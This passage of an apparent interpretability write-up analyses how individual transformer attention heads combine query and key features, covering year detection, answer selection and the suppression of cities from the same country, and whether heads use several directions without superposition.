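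The feature pairs give better evidence. In the year examples, a key feature for "1" matched a query feature for the remaining three digits, and the features most strongly connected to a years feature were all about years. A more direct test would score each behaviour's queries against the keys of the other two behaviours.

A description based on examples can also get the range of years wrong. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although both the attention patterns and the feature pairs had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999.

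A head can show several behaviours while using a single query direction. In the small model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the head that attends most to the previous token puts only about 60% of its attention there. It uses the same query component to attend to the previous token and to punctuation further back.

### One cloud of relevant content

Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues looked up one of these heads in HeadVis, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have the more general role of helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying which item comes next.

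Researchers compared one attention head's behaviour on a multiple-choice question, a piece of code for classifying sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, key features marked some content as relevant, query features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the head copied the content. But the features were different each time, and the multiple-choice query feature never occurred together with the sentiment key feature. It is therefore unclear whether the head has one behaviour or many that only look alike.

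The plots of queries, keys and outputs each showed one continuous cloud, so the researchers instead multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and checked which other features ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple choice. These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, and the same was true on the query side.

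Key weights can bring perpendicular features together because they discard most of the residual stream's dimensions. Suppose that the stream has three dimensions, the head has two, and

W_K (x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂, x₃)

The features f = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, but both become the key (1, 0), so every query gives them the same score. A list of feature pairs would have separate entries for f and g, although the head uses one direction for both.

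How close the features are in key space depends on the head's coordinates, unless the features are exactly parallel. Some closeness is also likely by chance. If a dictionary's ten million features pointed in random directions in a 128-dimensional head, the cosine between any feature and its nearest neighbour would be about 0.45. However, chance neighbours would have unrelated meanings, so the common theme among the observed features is more convincing than their closeness.

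This is good evidence that the head uses a similar direction for several kinds of relevant content, but not that it uses one direction for everything. If the features form a continuous cloud, each can have close neighbours even when features at opposite ends are far apart. One could test whether two tasks share a direction by moving a query from a multiple-choice prompt into a sentiment prompt, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with categories. If the tasks share a direction, the head should still attend to the relevant content.

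Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples this closely, and "relevant content" is too vague a description to check against every example in a dataset.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone, then tested them on new stories. The best program for each head overlapped with the real attention by an average of 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in Llama-3B. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because many GPT-2 heads attend mainly to the first token, which is easy to predict. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head.

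Programs of this kind would have particular trouble with heads that respond to information not in the token itself, such as the third head from Haiku.

### A direction for each country

This head mostly attends between places, but sometimes to or from people or sports teams. Its choices seemed odd at first. It attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known as a Net. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

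Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids items that belong together, a behavior they call same-set suppression. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in the same country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with the 20% expected if the head had ranked the cities at random.

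They then measured the geometry with separate prompts, taking each country's query from "The country X" and each city's key from "The city X is well known", and centred both sets. The mean cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, the mean cosine between a country and its own cities was +0.17, so the query and key weights reverse the sign.

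A change of coordinates can alter the size of the −0.47 cosine but not its negative sign. It doesn't change the dot product of a centred query and key, so it can change their cosine only by changing their lengths, which are always positive. For example, q′ = (1, 3) and k′ = (−1, 0) have a dot product of −1 and a cosine of −0.32. Tripling the query's first coordinate and dividing the key's by three gives (3, 3) and (−1/3, 0), which still have a dot product of −1 but have a cosine of −0.71.

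Strictly, this argument applies to each country-city pair separately, because an average over pairs with mixed signs could change sign. That is unlikely here, since Luger and colleagues' plot shows a clear diagonal of negative values for countries and their own cities.

The average cosine of +0.01 for other cities is partly a result of centring. The centred queries sum to zero over all countries, so their dot products with any one city's key also sum to zero. If the 48 countries' queries had equal length and a city's key had a cosine of −0.47 with its own country's query, its cosines with the other 47 would have to average +0.01. The individual values in the plot are more informative, and they were also near zero.

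They suggest that the head uses many directions. If the countries lay around a circle in two dimensions, each would also suppress its neighbours' cities. More generally, take a table of cosines with one city per country. The number of dimensions r that it needs satisfies

r ≥ (sum of the diagonal)² / (sum of the squares of all entries)

The head can't apply the same rule to all the countries with a single direction. Suppose there are 50 countries and every diagonal entry is −0.47. The head then needs at least 9 dimensions if the other entries are typically 0.15 in size, and at least 33 if they are typically 0.05.

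### Ivory Coast and Zambia

In ordinary text, the rule was harder to recognise. In one of the head's strong examples, a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pair that contributed most to this score was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key.

The passage mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit, before the word "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head attends from "a" to that name and writes Zambian features at "a". The same-set head then reads those features, although the word "a" itself doesn't suggest Zambia.

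When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The rule predicts this, and the result is stronger evidence than another set of purpose-built sentences because the passage came from the dataset. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27. Same-set suppression explains why attention is so low for Zambia, but not why it is so much higher for Ivory Coast than for most other foreign countries.

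The Ivory Coast and Zambian features raise the score, even though the mean cosine for unrelated places was close to zero. Centring may account for the difference. If the head's mean query favours places in general, two place features will raise the uncentred score unless a country-specific term cancels the effect. The head would then combine a shared direction that raises attention to places with separate directions that lower attention to places from the same country. The head's top tokens are mostly places, which fits this explanation, but Luger and colleagues didn't test it.

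Many of the head's other examples don't clearly follow the rule. Some aren't about places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

### Several behaviours without superposition

Many heads seem to have more than one role. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that predicts the next item in a sequence but also completes acronyms and copies earlier tokens. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected the ten output features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Their estimate relies on human judgement of the heads' outputs, so it doesn't show whether the roles use different query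 and key directions.

A head that handles two unrelated things, such as years and newlines, is not necessarily using superposition, because it can write information about each along a different direction. Later layers can then distinguish the two from that head's output alone. This is not true of neurons in the layers that process each token separately. Each neuron always writes along the same direction, so one with two unrelated meanings must be using superposition, and later layers need other neurons to distinguish the meanings.

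A head with 128 dimensions could easily fit three behaviours that need a few dimensions each without overlap, and the line-width head's queries and keys have a similar number of dimensions. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head's behaviours avoid overlapping, or whether they are also in superposition with those of other heads.

They suggest trying to split the head into three, one for each behaviour, and checking whether the three outputs add up to the original. If the behaviours use separate directions, the query-key matrix should divide roughly into

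M ≈ M_years + M_words + M_newlines

where each part gives almost constant scores on inputs that belong to the other two. Splitting the matrix isn't enough, though, because each new head would have its own softmax and would need a sink token for inputs where its behaviour doesn't apply. In the original head, keys for different behaviours also compete for the same attention, and three separate heads would lose that competition.

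A successful split would show that the three behaviours are separable, which the clusters only suggest. It should also reproduce less obvious details, such as the drop in attention after 1986.

Splitting may not work for the answer-selection head, which Luger and colleagues think could have a single behaviour that needs many dimensions at once. They suggest that two to six dimensions may be enough for most behaviours, a range in which researchers have interpreted features before, but that some behaviours may need nearly the full width of the head. Splitting one of these into one-dimensional matches would produce a long list of fragments, much like the special cases of induction that Jermyn and colleagues found. A behaviour that uses many dimensions can still be easy to describe. For example, same-set suppression probably needs dozens of directions for countries alone, but its rule can be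 stated in one sentence.
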